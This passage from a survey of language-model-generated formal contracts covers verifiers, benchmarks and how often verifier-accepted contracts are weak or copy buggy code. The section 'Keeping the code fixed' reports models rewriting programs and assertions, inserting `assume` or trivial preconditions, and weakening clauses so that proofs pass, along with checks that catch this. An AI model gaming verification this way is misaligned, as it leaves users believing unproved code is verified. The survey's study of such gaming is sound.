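3. Frama-C checks the result, and AutoSpec deletes the clauses that fail.
4. The model adds new clauses to the survivors, for up to five rounds.

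AutoSpec also has a more demanding test of success than SpecGen. Its contracts must be strong enough to prove an assertion in each program. In April 2024, AutoSpec did this for 199 of 251 C programs, when its best model was GPT-3.5-turbo. An empty contract would usually fail this test, but a contract can pass and still be far from complete. Wen and colleagues give the example of a bubble sort whose assertion requires ascending order. The sort's postcondition states that the output is in ascending order, but not that it is a permutation of the input.

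Splitting a program into pieces helps the model focus on each one, but the model may still miss what the code implies. *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a C function that averages the elements of an array. When asked only for a complete contract, a model required the array size to be positive, which prevents division by zero, but did not rule out overflow in the sum. As a result, Frama-C could not prove one of its obligations. To prevent such omissions, AutoACSL extracts facts from the code before the model writes anything. It lists the arithmetic that involves the inputs and asks for preconditions that make each operation safe. With this list in its prompt, the model added the bound that rules out the overflow. For loops, AutoACSL also supplies the bounds, the variables that change and a quantity that decreases.

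For postconditions, AutoACSL traces each result back through the code and prompts the model for clauses of the form "if this path's condition holds, the result is this expression". The model is then less likely to omit a branch, but more likely to write a contract that transcribes the code, which has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

Zhou and colleagues tested AutoACSL in June 2026 on 604 C programs from public collections. With Gemini-3, 98% of the contracts were free of syntax errors and Frama-C fully proved 96% of those, or about 94% of all programs. With Grok-4.1, the overall share was 67%. The extracted facts helped even the best model, Gemini-3, whose rate of full proofs was only about 77% when given only the code. On 57 programs, with both systems using GPT-3.5-turbo, AutoACSL succeeded on 45 and AutoSpec on 37.

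None of these numbers measures completeness. Zhou and colleagues report the average number of proof obligations as a sign that the contracts are substantial, but a program with many array accesses produces many obligations whatever its postcondition is. AutoACSL continues while the results improve, judging them first by the number of failed obligations and then by how many Frama-C proved, could not decide or ran out of time on. If no candidate passes in full, it keeps the one with the largest proved share, but leaving out a difficult postcondition can similarly raise that share without making the contract more complete.

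### Feedback on weak contracts

Once a proof succeeds, the verifier gives the model no feedback on whether the contract is too weak. *SPECMIND* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) adds this feedback by telling the model whether its postcondition catches mutants of the function. The postconditions are Python assertions run on tests, so the model needs no loop invariants, but nothing is proved. VeriAct gives similar feedback on Java contracts and does use a verifier.

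One function returns the largest number in a list that occurs at least as often as its own value, or −1 if there is none. A plain retry loop, which resubmits after each failure, used all twelve attempts on assertions that began with "the result is −1 or". A function that always returns −1 would satisfy all of them. SpecMind lets the model test an assertion, see the result and try a different approach before submitting. On this function, the model dropped the pattern after its fourth attempt failed, and its fifth also required that −1 be returned only when no number qualifies. The model chooses when to submit and when to stop, within a fixed limit, and SpecMind returns the best submission.

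Le and colleagues tested SpecMind with Llama 4 Scout on EvalPlus, a benchmark of 164 Python problems. With up to twelve attempts, 99.4% of the postconditions passed all tests, and on average they caught 89.6% of the mutants. A single prompt reached 73.3% and 36.0%. Most of this gain comes from the feedback, since the plain retry loop reached 98.7% and 85.8% with the same limit. When both methods had only four attempts and the same completeness target, the retry loop did better on both measures, presumably because SpecMind uses up attempts on exploring. The 89.6% is also somewhat inflated, because the same mutants guide the model and determine its score.

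For 23 hard problems, Le and colleagues then showed the model a mutant that its postcondition had missed and allowed four more attempts. Among the problems with a correct postcondition, the average share of mutants caught was 56.2% before this step and 85.1% after it. Seeing a specific missed mutant evidently helps the model more than knowing only that it missed one.

### How much repair adds

In a January 2026 experiment by Faria and colleagues, the verifier's error reports helped two recent models far more than they helped GPT-4. The experiment covered 110 Dafny programs with about 23 lines of code each, not counting contracts and other annotations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 worked in parallel, and the system kept the better output after each attempt. With five fresh attempts and no error reports, the pair solved 57.3% of the programs. With reports after each failure, they solved 94.5%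 within five attempts and 98.2%, or 108 programs, within eight. GPT-4 solved 29.1% without reports and 30.9% with them. Results from 2023 models may therefore understate the value of this feedback.

Faria and colleagues compared the provable contracts by hand with expert solutions and judged 106 of 110 logically equivalent. Of the other four, one had a postcondition that was too strong and three had preconditions that were too weak. Tests that should fail exposed all four, and Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected them. But the input in this experiment was unusually helpful, because every program came with descriptive comments and test assertions. The tests seldom exposed a weak postcondition that verifying the function's body had missed. This happened in seven of 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, leaving aside syntax errors and timeouts.

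Proof helpers were the main difficulty. In a statistical model of all the runs, each additional helper in the expert solution lowered the odds of success by about 44%, and each additional line of code by about 7%. The two unsolved programs, a fast modular exponentiation and a prime factorization, needed four and ten lemmas in the expert versions. In such cases, a model may write a good contract and still fail to find the proof. During repair, the model also leaves behind helpers that it added in one round and no longer needs in the next. The finished programs were 63.2% longer than the experts'. An automatic procedure that removed every line the proof didn't need cut the excess to 10.6%.

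Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFMBench*, tested which components of AutoSpec help newer models. Their benchmark has 630 C programs with assertions to prove, 360 of them from a 2025 verification competition. They tested only open-weight models, all released before late December 2025. The table gives the percentage of the 270 older programs that each model solved at the first attempt. "Reasoning" means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

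| Model | Prompt alone | Splitting only | Verifier feedback only | Full AutoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.3 | 31.9 | 43.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 6.3 | 32.2 | 36.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 27.4 | 33.5 | 55.1 | 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7 | 14.2 | 66.0 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 30.3 | 30.1 | 75.5 | 60.7 |

Verifier feedback helps every model. Splitting the program helps the two models that answer without reasoning, but the other three do better with feedback alone than with the full system. Xu and colleagues suspect that splitting hides the connections between parts of a program. This concern doesn't apply to AutoACSL, whose analysis adds facts to the prompt without splitting the code. These results suggest that a workflow designed around the weaknesses of GPT-3.5 can make a stronger model perform worse.

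Building on earlier rounds also works better than starting again. On the 360 newer programs, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 25.8% in five independent runs of AutoSpec and 57.5% in five successive rounds. When models still failed, the most common errors were in loop invariants, and missing clauses were more common than unnecessary ones.

### Training a small model

Another approach is to fine-tune the model. In *Breaking the Myth*, Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on about 1,500 examples, each consisting of a prompt, written reasoning and a postcondition. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning and postconditions. The researchers then filtered these with tests, and four doctoral students corrected them. The evaluation, published in July 2025, used 1,134 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in 17 Java projects. On the first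 try, 43.0% of the tuned model's postconditions compiled and passed the project's tests, compared with 12.5% before tuning and 44.0% for GPT-4o.

The tuned model sees the comment, the signature and outlines of related classes, but not the body of the method, because Zhang and colleagues want postconditions to be available before programmers write the code. The result therefore shows that a small model can learn to turn descriptions into formal conditions about as well as a large model of 2024. It is weak evidence about contracts written from code, where the model must follow what the statements do and supply preconditions and loop invariants that a verifier accepts.

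A postcondition can also pass the tests and still be incomplete. At least one generated postcondition held in the repaired program and failed in the buggy one for only 11.0% of the bugs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a method that should return an HTML `title` attribute with special characters escaped. An earlier system's postcondition required only that the result contain the original text. The tuned model's postcondition improves on this by requiring the escaped text, but it doesn't mention the attribute, so a method that returned only the escaped text would satisfy it.

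### Keeping the code fixed

A model that returns a whole annotated program can get its contract accepted by changing the program. Xu and colleagues found such changes in the answers of every model they prompted directly, at rates from 9% to 73% depending on the model and the set of programs. Some changes were harmless, such as turning a global variable into a macro. Others made the proof easier. In one program, the model had to prove that every element of an array was 0, and it rewrote the assertion to allow a 1 at some positions. The original assertion was true because the program never reaches those positions, but the model would have had to work that out to prove it. When they excluded altered programs, success rates fell by about a fifth on average.

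Their check parses the original and returned programs, ignores the annotations, and accepts the answer only if the two syntax trees match and all the original assertions are still there. A system can also avoid the problem by taking only the annotations from the model and inserting them into its own copy of the code. Without either precaution, the verifier may approve a different program from the one the user supplied.

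A model can also cheat through annotations. In Dafny, an `assume` statement makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, and `decreases *` turns off the termination check. Faria and colleagues forbid both in their prompts, along with removing test assertions, and still recommend that a person inspect the result. Searching for forbidden statements with a program is more reliable than forbidding them in a prompt. Neither safeguard would stop the precondition `false`, which contains no forbidden statement and leaves the code unchanged. Test code that calls the function catches it, because the verifier must prove the precondition at every call.

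## What verifier-accepted contracts for small functions capture

Two studies from 2026, one in Java and one in Rocq, measured how often verifier-accepted contracts for short functions are too weak. Both relied on provers that often fail to prove true statements, so their scores need careful interpretation.

### Four scores for a Java contract

The first version of *VeriAct* (Misu and colleagues, April 2026) compares Houdini, Daikon and six language models on two sets of short Java methods whose names reveal nothing about their purpose. The smaller set is SpecGen's benchmark of 120 methods. The larger contains 662 methods from FormalBench, a 2025 benchmark, and leaves out methods that return nothing, because their postconditions would have no result to constrain. The original benchmarks had three to five tests per method, and Misu and colleagues generated another 100 to 200 for each.

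They scored the contracts with a tool called Spec-Harness, which never runs the method. To test a postcondition Q, it replaces the method's body with a fixed input i and a fixed result o, and OpenJML tries to prove that Q holds for this pair. To test a precondition P, it fixes only the input. The test data consist of four sets:

- T: pairs (i, o) of an input and its right result
- M: pairs (i, o′) with an altered result, such as the right number plus or minus a small amount
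- I⁺: valid inputs
- I⁻: invalid inputs, such as an empty array for a method that needs at least one element

With ⊢ for "OpenJML proves" and ⊬ for "OpenJML does not prove", the scores are:

```
postcondition correctness  = |{(i, o)  ∈ T  : ⊢ Q(i, o)}|  / |T|
postcondition completeness = |{(i, o′) ∈ M  : ⊬ Q(i, o′)}| / |M|
precondition correctness   = |{i ∈ I⁺ : ⊢ P(i)}| / |I⁺|
precondition completeness  = |{i ∈ I⁻ : ⊬ P(i)}| / |I⁻|
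```

The postcondition `ensures true` scores 1 for correctness and 0 for completeness, and `ensures false` scores the reverse. Most contracts fall somewhere between these extremes. Consider this contract for a method that returns the largest element of an array:

```java
//@ requires a != null && a.length > 0;
//@ ensures (\forall int k; 0 <= k && k < a.length; a[k] <= \result);
```

The contract doesn't require the result to be in the array, so a method that always returned the largest possible integer would satisfy it. For the input [3, 7, 5], the right result is 7. If the altered results are 5, 6, 8 and 9, the contract rejects 5 and 6 but accepts 8 and 9, so its postcondition completeness is 0.5. Its other three scores are 1.

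### Half correct and half complete

Misu and colleagues call a contract "meaningfully verified" if OpenJML accepts it and both postcondition scores are at least 0.5. This threshold is lenient, since the contract above just reaches it despite omitting half of what "largest element" means. The definition does not use the precondition scores, so a contract that excludes most valid inputs can also qualify.

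Even so, the threshold reversed the ranking. On the smaller set, OpenJML accepted Houdini's contracts for 104 of the 120 methods (86.7%), compared with 66.7% for the best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from early 2026. With the threshold applied, Houdini fell to 2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 50%. On the larger set, Houdini fell from 54.2% to 0%, and the highest result for any model and prompt fell from 36.0% to below 11%.

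Misu and colleagues define the stricter rate in two ways, as a share of all methods and as a share of the accepted ones. Their comparisons with the acceptance rate only make sense under the first definition. Under the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 50% would be about a third of all methods.

A contract that OpenJML has accepted can still have a correctness score below 1 for two reasons. Its precondition may exclude some valid test inputs, so the original proof never covered them, or OpenJML may be unable to prove a true statement about a particular pair.

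Failed proofs also distort completeness. In the April version, an altered result counts as rejected whenever the proof fails, even if the solver ran out of time. Suppose a postcondition excludes only 20% of the altered results, and OpenJML manages to prove 60% of true statements. Correctness is then 0.6. Completeness is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, because OpenJML also fails on 40% of the altered results that the postcondition allows. This weak contract would count as meaningfully verified, but a perfect contract would not if OpenJML could prove only 40% of the checks on correct results. The October revision requires OpenJML to prove the rejection.

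### An agent that receives the scores

Misu and colleagues first tried to improve the prompts with an optimiser that used GPT-4o to rewrite them in response to OpenJML's errors. This raised the acceptance rate by at most seven percentage points on the smaller set and by less than one on the larger.

They then built an agent, also with GPT-4o, that can call OpenJML, a tool that classifies OpenJML's errors, and Spec-Harness. The agent drafts a contract, repairs it until OpenJML accepts it, then checks its Spec-Harness scores and revises it if they are too low, for up to three cycles. Compared with the best optimised prompts, the agent raised the share of meaningfully verified contracts by 5 percentage points on the smaller set and 12 on the larger.

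The gain was larger on the harder methods, where the first contract often passed OpenJML but would also have accepted altered results. The agent then tightened the postcondition and tried again. In most successful runs, the agent fixed syntax and type errors in the first cycle and strengthened the contract in the next. The methods that still failed typically needed complex quantified expressions, unusual loop invariants or additional lemmas.

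Some of the gain may come from the agent working towards the same scores used to evaluate it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gains may not carry over to a stronger model, which might need the feedback less or make better use of it.

### Expert contracts that fail the test

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, used a different approach called COINS. They presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The test uses the 164 short Python problems of the HumanEval benchmark. A model receives both the description of a problem and its code, and writes a contract in Rocq. The contract then goes through four stages:

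1. Rocq checks that the contract compiles.
2. A language model tries to prove that the contract holds for one input and its right result.
3. It tries to prove the same for all the other tests, of which there are 756 per problem on average.
4. It considers ten wrong results, which come from mutants of the code. If it judges that the contract allows one of them, it tries to prove this, and a successful proof eliminates the contract.

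Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the proofs for the main results because it did best on contracts written by human experts. The table shows the percentage of the 164 contracts left after each stage.

| Author of the contracts | Compiles | First right result | All right results | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.05 | 60.98 | 28.05 | 28.05 |
| GPT-5 | 67.07 | 46.34 | 15.24 | 15.24 |
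| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.76 | 45.12 | 14.63 | 14.63 |
| GPT-4o | 14.63 | 12.20 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.51 | 15.24 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.93 | 4.27 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Human experts | – | 75.61 | 30.49 | 30.49 |

The best score, 28.05% by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, may understate how many of these functions the model can specify. Experts with years of theorem-prover experience spent several person-weeks on their contracts and reviewed one another's work, yet only 30.49% of their contracts passed. It is unlikely that most of those contracts are wrong, so most of the failures probably come from the proofs.

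This limit is severe because each contract faces 756 tests, and a single failed proof eliminates it. If a prover succeeded on 99.8% of true statements and its failures were independent, it would complete all 756 proofs for only about 22% of correct contracts (0.998⁷⁵⁶ ≈ 0.22). Real failures are not independent and tend to cluster in certain contracts.

Dividing 28.05 by 30.49 would not give Gemini's true ability either, because it may write contracts in a form that suits its own proofs. The share of its contracts that are correct on the tests could be anywhere from 28%, which provably allow every right result, to 78%, which compile. Some of the contracts that failed to compile needed only small repairs. Among 156 compilation failures by the three strongest models, 22% lacked an import statement and 45% confused types, such as two integer types that Rocq treats as distinct.

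The stage with wrong results eliminated none of the 107 contracts that reached it. Yang and colleagues conclude that a contract passing all the tests is usually precise enough. But only the ten wrong results can expose a weak contract.

It is uncertain how well the accepted contracts capture what the functions should do. The prover had already completed hundreds of proofs for each of these contracts, so it could probably have proved that a contract allowed a wrong result. But it attempts that proof only after judging that the contract allows one, so a weak contract survives if the prover misjudges it as sound. Some independent evidence comes from 29 problems on which both an expert's contract and a model's had passed. Gemini proved nine of these pairs equivalent, and Yang and colleagues confirmed three more by hand. For the other 17, Gemini could not prove that either contract implied the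 other, which leaves open whether they differ.

### What a failed proof can mean

Yang and colleagues formalise the problem using p, the probability that a prover finds a proof of a given true statement. The probability is zero for a false statement because Rocq checks every proof. A successful proof therefore shows that the statement is true, but a failed attempt may mean either that the statement is false or that it is true but hard to prove.

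The prover passed about 30% of the expert-written contracts. Suppose that a model writes 100 contracts, 50 of them correct, and that the prover passes 30% of the correct ones and none of the others. It would then pass 15 contracts and fail 85. Of the 85 that fail, 35 (41%) would be correct.

A clear contract can lead to an awkward proof, as in one HumanEval problem where the function sorts the elements at every third position of a list and leaves the others in place. An expert's contract states that the output is a permutation of the input, that the other elements do not move, and that the elements at every third position are in ascending order. For the input [9, 1, 3, 2, 8, 5, 4], the output is [2, 1, 3, 4, 8, 5, 9]. A person can easily see that the two lists contain the same numbers, but the proof in Rocq must establish this formally. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini often struggled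 with permutations because it tried to prove them from basic definitions instead of using the right library lemmas.

Other proofs fail because the model's script doesn't match what remains to be proved. When a contract has three parts, Rocq may solve the first two automatically. If the script still begins with a step for the first part, Rocq applies that step to the third and reports an error. Whether a proof succeeds also depends on the form of the contract. When Yang and colleagues wrote a second version of the expert contracts that used no recursive functions, Gemini proved far fewer of the tests, although the functions being specified and their intended behaviour were the same.

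Automatic solvers cause similar uncertainty. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) introduced FormalBench and recorded "unknown" results from OpenJML separately from failures. They found that most unknown results came from contracts with too little detail for a proof, and few from programs that were too complex. On manual inspection, the contracts with unknown results were generally better than those that failed outright. They attributed the failures mainly to wrong clauses, preconditions that were wrong or too weak, and missing information about what the program does.

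*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examined contracts for C programs and attributed 94% of the errors to limited knowledge of the verifier. A model might therefore interpret a function correctly and still write a contract that VeriFast cannot use.

### Scores from different benchmarks

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.63% in COINS, although it and GPT-5.2 had together solved 98.2% of the Dafny programs in the experiment by Faria and colleagues. The difference is mostly due to the test conditions. In the Dafny experiment, the models had comments, test assertions and error reports, and an automatic solver did much of the proving. In COINS, the model had one attempt at each contract, and another model then had to write hundreds of Rocq proofs.

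The same system can get very different results on the same programs. SpecGen succeeded on 100 of its 120 benchmark programs with ten trials per program. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran it in *Path2Spec* with one trial per program, also using GPT-3.5-turbo, and it succeeded on 60.

In 2025, Le-Cong and colleagues tested models on the full set of 700 Java programs in FormalBench. Without examples in the prompt, the verifier accepted about 10% of the better models' contracts. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with 16.6%, when the prompt included examples and guided it through the task in steps. On programs with loops, success stayed below 10%. Repair prompts for particular kinds of error raised the best overall rates from about 16% to 20%.

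The verifier accepted only 15.0% of the contracts GPT-4o wrote with its best prompt, but those contracts caught 86.4% of the mutants, which made them look strong. A year later, Misu and colleagues found that few accepted contracts for nearly the same programs were even half correct and half complete. The results may differ partly because many mutants fail verification for reasons unrelated to the postcondition.

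Le-Cong and colleagues also rewrote programs without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming variables. Models failed on the rewritten version in 27% to 39% of the cases where they had succeeded on the original. Le-Cong and colleagues took this as evidence that the models depend on surface patterns. Some of the failures may be due to chance, though, because the models' answers varied from run to run.

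*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, a benchmark paper from March 2026, gave 24 models a description and a few examples for each of 40 programs, but no code. The models wrote preconditions and postconditions as Python functions, which the researchers compared with reference solutions on tests. This required no proof, so a weak prover could not lower the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best, and its reported counts imply that about three quarters of its 400 postconditions passed every test.

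Preconditions were easier than postconditions in this benchmark. Many were simple, and descriptions often state them directly, for example by calling an array "non-empty". Code may only imply such a requirement, through a division or an array access. One task asked for the string with the longest run of a repeated letter. The best models wrote postconditions that also counted repeated digits, and these passed 93% of the tests. A model given the code could determine whether it checks for letters.

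Tests can miss errors in postconditions even when they run every branch of a program. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* started with handwritten tests that covered every branch. Additional generated tests then exposed errors in 9.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's postconditions that had passed the handwritten ones.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of VeriAct or COINS with models from the second half of 2026. The closest results also start from descriptions. In October, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 350 Lean tasks in *Beyond Type-checking*. With one direct prompt and no retries, 299 of its contracts (85%) compiled. In November, *AuXSpec* compared newer models within its own system on 30 problems. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 succeeded on all 30 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 29, so this test is too easy to separate the best models.

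These results suggest that the syntax errors that held back earlier models are becoming less important. They don't show how complete current models' contracts are when the models are given only code. Nair and colleagues also constructed a contract that scored perfectly on postconditions even though its precondition excluded every required input.

### What the contracts include and what they leave out

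*Path2Spec* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) provides the best evidence on typical omissions. Its system prompts a model to list the paths through a function, with the condition that leads to each path and the result it produces. The model then writes a contract for each path, OpenJML checks the contracts, and the system merges them. If this fails, the system splits the program at its first branch and tries again.

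The newest model Huang, Sun and colleagues used was GPT-5, in its August 2025 version. They tested it on SpecGen's 120 programs, which average 12.6 lines and have at most 32. OpenJML accepted 87.5% of the contracts *Path2Spec* generated with GPT-5 and 66.7% of those SpecGen generated with the same model. To test completeness, they used 173 pairs of preconditions and postconditions from experts. A solver checked whether each generated precondition allowed at least the inputs the expert's allowed, and whether each generated postcondition was at least as strict as the expert's.

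| Result for GPT-5 | SpecGen | *Path2Spec* |
|---|---|---|
| At least as strong as the expert's | 45.1% | 65.9% |
| Weaker than the expert's | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Mixed or undecided | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Failed verification | 22.0% | 10.4% |

GPT-5 could usually identify a function's separate cases. On 81 programs for which a symbolic-execution tool also produced usable results, GPT-5 described 91.0% of the paths correctly and missed 0.4%. So when a contract for a short function omits a branch, the model can often identify that branch but has not written a clause for it. Asking for the cases one by one helps, but the contract may then merely transcribe the code.

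Without this guidance, models often merge several cases into one overly broad statement. Huang, Sun and colleagues give the example of a method with three paths, which return −1, the larger of two numbers, or a number that divides both. The generated postcondition states only that the result lies between the smallest and largest possible integers, which is true of every `int`. The `changeCase` contract has a milder form of the same fault because it gives a range where an exact result was available.

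Huang, Sun and colleagues reran SpecGen and found that between 25% and 33% of its accepted contracts with GPT-3.5-turbo had no postcondition or only `ensures true`. With DeepSeek-R1, the share was 13% to 19%. They suggest that when a program is difficult, models tend to weaken or drop clauses until the verifier accepts the contract. This makes the contract worse if the original clause was right and only the proof was missing.

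Clauses that describe what a loop accumulates are particularly hard to verify. A model may describe a total with JML's `\sum`, but Le-Cong and colleagues found that OpenJML could not reason about such expressions without additional functions and lemmas. A bound on the total is easier to prove than its exact value. In the cases that VeriAct's agent could not solve, the model likewise had difficulty expressing the necessary invariants and lemmas.

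For short functions with simple branches and a single return value, a model like GPT-5 can usually produce a contract that covers the main cases, provided that the system prompts for those cases separately and checks the result. Preconditions and exact results after loops are less reliable. Spec-Harness does not check frame conditions or what a method guarantees when it throws an exception, so a contract can omit both and still score 1 on all four measures.

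## What the code does and what it was meant to do

The studies in the previous section mostly assumed that the given code was correct, but people usually verify code because they don't know whether it is correct. If a model writes a contract that describes what buggy code does, the bug becomes part of the contract and the proof succeeds.

### The circularity argument

Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, put a small bug into a C function that checks whether a string is a palindrome. In outline, the function reads:

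```c
int is_palindrome(const char *str) {
    int left = 0, right = strlen(str);
    while (left < right)
        if (str[left++] != str[right--]) return 0;
    return 1;
}
```

`strlen` counts the characters in a string, excluding the null character that marks its end. For `aba`, `right` therefore starts at 3, the position of the null character. The null character differs from the first `a`, so the function returns 0, as it does for every other non-empty string. Starting `right` at `strlen(str) - 1` fixes the bug.

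Suppose a model describes this code accurately:

```c
ensures \result == 1 <==> strlen(str) == 0;
```

With a suitable loop invariant, a verifier can prove this postcondition. But the proof only checks the code against a description of the same code, without using the fact that `aba` is a palindrome.

Code that returns a wrong result on a valid input violates every complete contract for the intended behaviour. Any contract that the code satisfies therefore misses the bug, even if it does not copy it.

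In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of contract that fail to expose a bug. A "weak" contract is too loose, such as one that requires only that the palindrome function return 0 or 1. A "misled" contract follows the code's wrong behaviour, like the postcondition above.

Verifier feedback can add to the problem. If the model first writes a contract for the intended behaviour, the proof fails on buggy code. A system that revises the contract until the proof succeeds will then push the model towards a contract that describes the buggy behaviour.

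### What a model knows besides the code

A model can use the function's name, any comments, and general knowledge of similar programs, as well as the code's behaviour, which the circularity argument assumes is its only source. Few programmers would take a function named `is_palindrome` to be a test for the empty string, and a model may not either. If it writes a contract for palindromes instead, the proof fails, and the failure can lead a programmer to the bug.

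A generated contract can reveal a bug only if the model infers the intended behaviour and specifies it even where the code behaves differently. Someone also has to distinguish the resulting failure from the many failures that bugs don't cause.

Granberry and colleagues tested the model's role with 50 C programs, which ranged from textbook algorithms such as binary search to functions of one or two lines. They prepared four versions of each program: the original, one with a subtle bug, one with placeholders as function names, and one with both changes. DeepSeek-R1 wrote three contracts for each version, nearly 600 in all, and the researchers read its reasoning. The study appeared in a journal in 2026, but the version of DeepSeek-R1 it used dates from January 2025.

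The model identified the purpose of the program in all but three cases. In those three, the program had both a bug and placeholder names, and the bug made it resemble a different sensible program. When the buggy programs kept their function names, the model noticed the bug in 110 of 150 runs, and it did about as well when the names were placeholders. It had the most trouble with famous but harder algorithms, where it noticed the bug in only nine of 30 runs. One of these algorithms was Kahan's summation algorithm, which reduces rounding errors when adding many numbers. The model recognised it immediately, but spent most of its reasoning on which properties to specify.

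In every reasoning trace that Granberry and colleagues examined, the model based its contract on the code as given, even when it found a bug. For the palindrome function, it detected that `right` started one position too far along but still wrote a contract for the faulty version. These traces don't fit the claim in the paper's introduction that such models almost always targeted the intended behaviour. The prompt may partly explain why the contracts followed the code, since it required annotations that "describe the functional behavior of the program" and prohibited changes to the code.

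The contracts came closer to the intended behaviour when the prompt asked for it and mentioned that the code might have bugs. On the palindrome function, the model reasoned that `right` was probably meant to start at `strlen(str) - 1`, and that the contract should reflect this. Granberry and colleagues don't report how often the new prompt worked. They also told the model not to write loop invariants, so a verifier could not have checked most contracts for programs with loops.

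This is good evidence that a model can recover the intention behind familiar code. But binary search probably appeared many times in DeepSeek-R1's training data, unlike one company's rules for refunds.

### What analysis tools change

Granberry and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-R1 the output of two analysis tools, this time run on 55 C programs with no known bugs. PathCrawler generates inputs that make the program follow different paths and records the results. EVA estimates which values each variable can have and lists possible runtime errors, such as overflow. Without either tool, the model wrote about 20% more clauses.

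PathCrawler's examples led to more abstract postconditions. One program makes five comparisons on its argument and returns the number that are true. From the code alone, the model wrote a postcondition that summed the same five comparisons. With the examples, it wrote an equivalent list of cases, such as a result of 5 when the argument is −1. However, too few examples could mislead the model. Another program adds a dot wherever a line break is followed by a dot. PathCrawler's only example of this had the pattern at the start of the text, and the model's contract covered only that position.

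When the prompt included EVA's warnings, the model wrote more preconditions but sometimes specified little else. For a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides, the model normally wrote a condition for each of the four possible results. With EVA's report, it wrote preconditions to prevent overflow and required only that the result be between 1 and 4.

Neither PathCrawler nor EVA has any information about what the program should do. PathCrawler records what the code returns, so on buggy code some of its examples would be wrong. An EVA warning may reveal a real bug, but a precondition that rules out the dangerous inputs makes callers responsible for avoiding them. The proof then succeeds even if the function was supposed to handle those inputs.

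### When the model also has the requirement

One remedy is to tell the model what the program is for. Wang and colleagues gave three models the code and a description of the task, but didn't tell them whether the code was correct. They used 1,403 C programs from 500 programming-contest problems, averaging 33 lines each. Human contestants had written the original programs, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Each model wrote one ACSL contract per program with its reasoning mode off, and the researchers used Frama-C to try to prove that the program satisfied the contract.

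| Model | Correct programs accepted (of 500) | Buggy programs accepted (of 903) | Misled contracts | Weak contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 48 | 35 |

The two right-hand columns split the buggy programs that Frama-C accepted by whether the contract was misled or weak. Misled contracts outnumber weak ones for every model, so the failure that the circularity argument describes does occur, even when the model is given the requirement.

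How strongly a successful proof suggests that a program is free of bugs depends heavily on the model. With GPT-5.5, 33 of the 159 accepted programs (21%) had a bug. With GPT-5.4-mini, 83 of 156 did (53%), which is only a little below the 64% in the whole benchmark. These percentages would be lower in a collection with a smaller share of buggy programs.

A failed proof was weak evidence of a bug. When GPT-5.5 wrote a contract with valid syntax, the proof failed for 95% of the buggy programs and 67% of the correct ones. A programmer who investigated every failure would spend much of the time checking correct code.

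Wang and colleagues estimated how many contracts stated the requirement by turning them into runtime checks and running up to 40 tests on each buggy program. They counted a contract as faithful if the proof failed and the checks rejected more than 40% of the wrong executions. By this measure, about a quarter of the buggy programs got a faithful contract (26.0% with GPT-5.5 and slightly fewer with the other two models). This rough estimate may be too high, because a contract did not also have to accept the right executions, so `ensures false` would qualify. It may also be too low, because some of the 303 GPT-5.5 contracts that the method could not classify, many of them complex, may have been faithful.

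Adding the requirement also made proofs harder. GPT-5.5's contracts passed for 183 of the 500 correct programs when it had only the code, and for 126 when it had both. One task is to compute the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure that grows by a layer at each step, and the code uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. Given the requirement as well, it defined the figure layer by layer, and Frama-C could not prove that the layers add up to the formula. The contract that failed was more useful, because proving it would have shown that the formula is right.

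RULER, a method by Wang and colleagues, tries to keep the requirement and the code apart. The model first derives a contract from the requirement alone, then revises it using the code and Frama-C's feedback. Another model call acts as a judge and can end the process while the proof is still failing. On buggy programs, the revisions raised the number of faithful contracts from 220 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 for DeepSeek-v4-pro, but lowered it from 256 to 251 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate of faithful contracts peaked after one round of revision, and Wang and colleagues suspect that later rounds moved some contracts towards the faulty code.

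GPT-5.5 could often detect a mismatch when it didn't have to write a formal contract. In HoarePrompt, an earlier method, a model describes the program's state in ordinary language step by step and then judges whether the code meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on correct and buggy programs) of 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5. The paper gives 0.26 for GPT-5.5's contracts, but it counts the rejection of a buggy program as a success only if the contract was faithful. If every rejection counts, the score calculated from the paper's table is 0.61. The model's main difficulty therefore seems to be writing a faithful contract that Frama-C can prove. Reasoning mode might have helped, since DeepSeek-R1 found its bugs while reasoning.

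### Contracts from callers

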